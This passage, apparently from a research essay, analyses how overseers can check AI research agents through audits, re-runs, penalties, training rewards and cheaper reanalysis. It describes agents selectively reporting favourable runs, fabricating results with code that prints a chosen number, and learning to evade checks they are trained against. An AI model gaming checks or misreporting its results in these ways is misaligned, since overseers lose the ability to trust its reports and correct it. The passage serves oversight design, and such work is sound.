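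Random checks also miss most of the important results. If the overseer will base important decisions, such as how to train the next model, on five of the 200 results, there is a 77% chance that the ten drawn include none of them. The overseer should re-run all five before acting on them. Nine fresh runs of each would add 45 runs a month and detect a true gain of one point 91% of the time. The overseer should then rely on the mean of the fresh runs, which is unbiased whether or not the agent reported selectively.

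### What a penalty can mean

An AI agent has no salary or reputation to lose, so the obvious penalty is to reject its work. Rejecting only the flagged results isn't enough to deter selective reporting, because the agent loses nothing beyond what it gained by selecting. At the plan's audit probability of 5%, the deterrence condition requires a penalty of about 65 times the gain from one selective report. Yao and colleagues' tests for a swapped model rarely miss a swap or raise a false alarm, so a penalty of about 20 times the saving is enough at the same audit probability. Rejecting the whole month's work might be enough to deter selective reporting, but the overseer would also lose many sound results.

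The overseer can also reduce the agent's autonomy. It might require a plan before each experiment, choose the random seeds itself, or check a larger share of the reports. These restrictions make selective reporting harder even if the prospect of them does not deter the agent. They are also easy to reverse, so imposing them after a false alarm does less damage than discarding the work would.

Deterrence, by contrast, only works on an agent that takes future checks into account. An agent that starts each task with no memory of the last one can be deterred by earlier penalties only if it learns about them from its instructions or training. An overseer could test whether a warning works by adding one to the instructions of half its agents, chosen at random, and comparing the average gaps of the two groups.

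The third option is to use the results of the checks in training. The agent then doesn't need to foresee a penalty, because training strengthens whatever behaviour earns more reward on average. False alarms matter less, since they average out over thousands of tasks. But the deterrence condition still applies, because the agent will learn to report selectively if selective reports earn more on average despite the penalties.

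Payment by re-run, described earlier, avoids this because selection doesn't raise the average payment. A training reward can also be as negative as necessary, whereas a person may be unable to pay what they owe. But the reward is noisy. With 5% of reports checked, the reward for an honest report worth 1 point has a standard deviation of 4.9 points, so training would need many more examples than it would with a precise reward.

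The reward also has to penalise fabrication. An agent trained only to keep the gap between its reported and re-run results small could learn to write code that prints a favourable number with a little noise, as the code for the paper reporting an 85.5% success rate did. Falck and colleagues included scientific integrity among their judge's five criteria and hid the criteria from the agent to discourage it from tailoring its work to them. But the final score was the average of the five, so an attempt could score zero for integrity and still earn up to 0.8 out of 1. Salunkhe and colleagues were stricter and gave a score of zero overall to any attempt that copied or typed in its result.

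Training an agent against a check can also teach it to evade that check, so an overseer should keep at least one kind of check out of training. For example, the overseer could reward the agent based on re-runs of its results and use the computers' job records only for monitoring. If the gaps between reported and re-run results shrink but the records still show ten runs for each one reported, the agent has learned to pass the re-run check while still choosing which runs to report.

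### Experiments too costly to repeat

The monthly plan needs 40 runs, so whether it is affordable depends on how long each run takes and how many processors it uses. Salunkhe and colleagues limited each experiment to 96 hours on one high-end graphics processor, which cost about $190 at their prices. At that price, the plan would cost about $7,700 a month. If each run cost $1 million, the plan would cost $40 million a month.

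Expense also limits selective reporting, as it does in clinical trials, but only if the overseer sets a firm computing budget, because the agent doesn't pay for its runs. Even a single large run leaves the agent many choices, such as which saved version of the model to report, which tests to include and how to score them. The overseer can redo all of these with the existing model, without repeating the run, so for very expensive experiments it should put most of its effort into robustness reanalysis.

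Another option is to repeat the experiment on a smaller scale, as the Replica tasks require. A small version can show whether the method has any effect. It can't test for selection in the usual way, because the true effect may differ between the two scales and so no longer cancels out of the gap between the reported and repeated results. Small versions also often leave the question unsettled. In the ICML project, many claims remained undecided because the agents had tested them only on a limited scale. For training runs, the overseer can instead replay a random sample of the steps to check that the run happened as described, as Xia and colleagues propose.

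Some experiments become impossible to repeat because a model they depend on is withdrawn. Luo and colleagues had to run The AI Scientist v2 with a substitute coding model because the standard model's developer had withdrawn it. Any study of a commercial AI model faces the same risk. An overseer can't prevent a withdrawal, but can have the agent save every answer the model gives so that other people can at least reanalyse the answers later.
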